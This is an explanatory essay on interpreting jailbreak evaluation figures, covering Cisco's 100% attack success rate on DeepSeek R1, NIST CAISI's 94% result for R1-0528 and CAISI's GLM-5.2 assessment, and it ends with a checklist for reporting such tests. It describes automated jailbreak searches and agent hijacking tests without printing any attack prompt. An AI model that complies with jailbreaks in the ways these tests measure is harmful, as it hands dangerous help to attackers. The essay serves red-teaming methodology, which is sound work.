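Early in 2025 the networking company Cisco announced that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, had a 100% attack success rate. Cisco had drawn 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, run an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on them, and counted a request as a success if the algorithm found a jailbreak. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had used "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts" and that the model had failed every test, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that 50 well-known jailbreaks had all worked.

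The mix of harms can't distort a rate of 100%, because the observed rate must also be 100% in every category sampled. But 50 requests spread over HarmBench's seven main categories come to about seven each, and seven successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true rate of 65%. The algorithm could also have found a different prompt for each request. The result is therefore good evidence that a search could break R1 on many kinds of request, but weak evidence that any one rewriting works across them.

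The US government published a similar headline figure that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

If CAISI used the same requests and technique for every model, such a large difference is strong evidence that the technique worked better on R1-0528 than on the American models. NIST also chose DeepSeek's most secure model for the comparison, so the 94% isn't the worst of several results. The figures are much less informative about transfer between harms. In its summary, NIST doesn't name the technique or the harms, or give the number of requests, the rule for judging responses, or the rate without a jailbreak. Even with a 94% overall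 rate, the technique could have failed every time on a harm that made up 6% of the requests. The 8% is also an average. If it gave equal weight to all four American models in the evaluation, the rate could have been 32% on one of them and zero on the others.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction saying the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models "are easier to subvert". DeepSeek's models also did badly in the evaluation's tests of AI agent hijacking, but the conclusion is much broader than a result for one unnamed jailbreak technique can support.

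CAISI gave far more detail in a later evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced that the model seemed potentially more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the tests behind that statement, so the two headlines can be compared.

| | DeepSeek summary, 2025 | GLM-5.2 assessment, 2026 |
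|---|---|---|
| Requests | "Overtly malicious"; number not given | 30 private cyber requests, plus a separate set on biology |
| Technique | One common technique, not named | For cyber, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Judge | Not given | Language models, which looked for full compliance |
| Harms | Not given | Cyber and biology, reported separately |
| Rate without a jailbreak | Not given | Given for both harms |

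"More robust to jailbreaks" therefore means more robust on the two kinds of harm CAISI tested, which didn't include fraud, hate, self-harm or child sexual exploitation. Even for those two, the results don't measure transfer unless the same jailbreak worked best on both.

Picking the most effective of 30 jailbreaks is a sensible way to imitate a capable attacker, but luck can inflate the best score, as it can when evaluators choose settings. If each jailbreak had a true success rate of 10% and was tested on 30 requests, with independent results, the best would score about 22% on average. In its agent hijacking tests, CAISI avoided this problem by using a separate development set to choose the attacks.

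The GLM-5.2 results also show that a success rate for a single category can mislead. The model refused most of the 30 cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. It never refused on ten longer tasks, in which it had to develop working exploits for software flaws. Those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, so they don't test the same safeguard. But if an evaluator combined both kinds of task into one "cyber" rate, the result would depend largely on how many of each were included.

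CAISI also found that jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the answers. For biology, it measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so those results can't show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

### What a report needs to state

Nguyen and colleagues provide a long checklist for reproducing a jailbreak test. Readers need only the items below to judge whether a technique transfers between harms.

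| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Technique | The exact version and settings, whether they were the same for every harm, and how many others the evaluator tried |
| Target | The model version, and any filters around it |
| Harms | Every category tested, the number of distinct prompts in each, and any category left out |
| Prompts | How the evaluator selected them, and how many rewrites kept the original aim |
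| Success | The rule for each category, and the judge's error rates by category, with and without the technique |
| Attempts | The number per prompt, and the rule for combining them |
| Baseline | The result for plain prompts in each category, with the same number of attempts |
| Results | Successes and totals for each category on each model, with margins of error that allow for repeated prompts |
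| Comparison | The scale, and the largest difference that counts as "similar", both chosen in advance |
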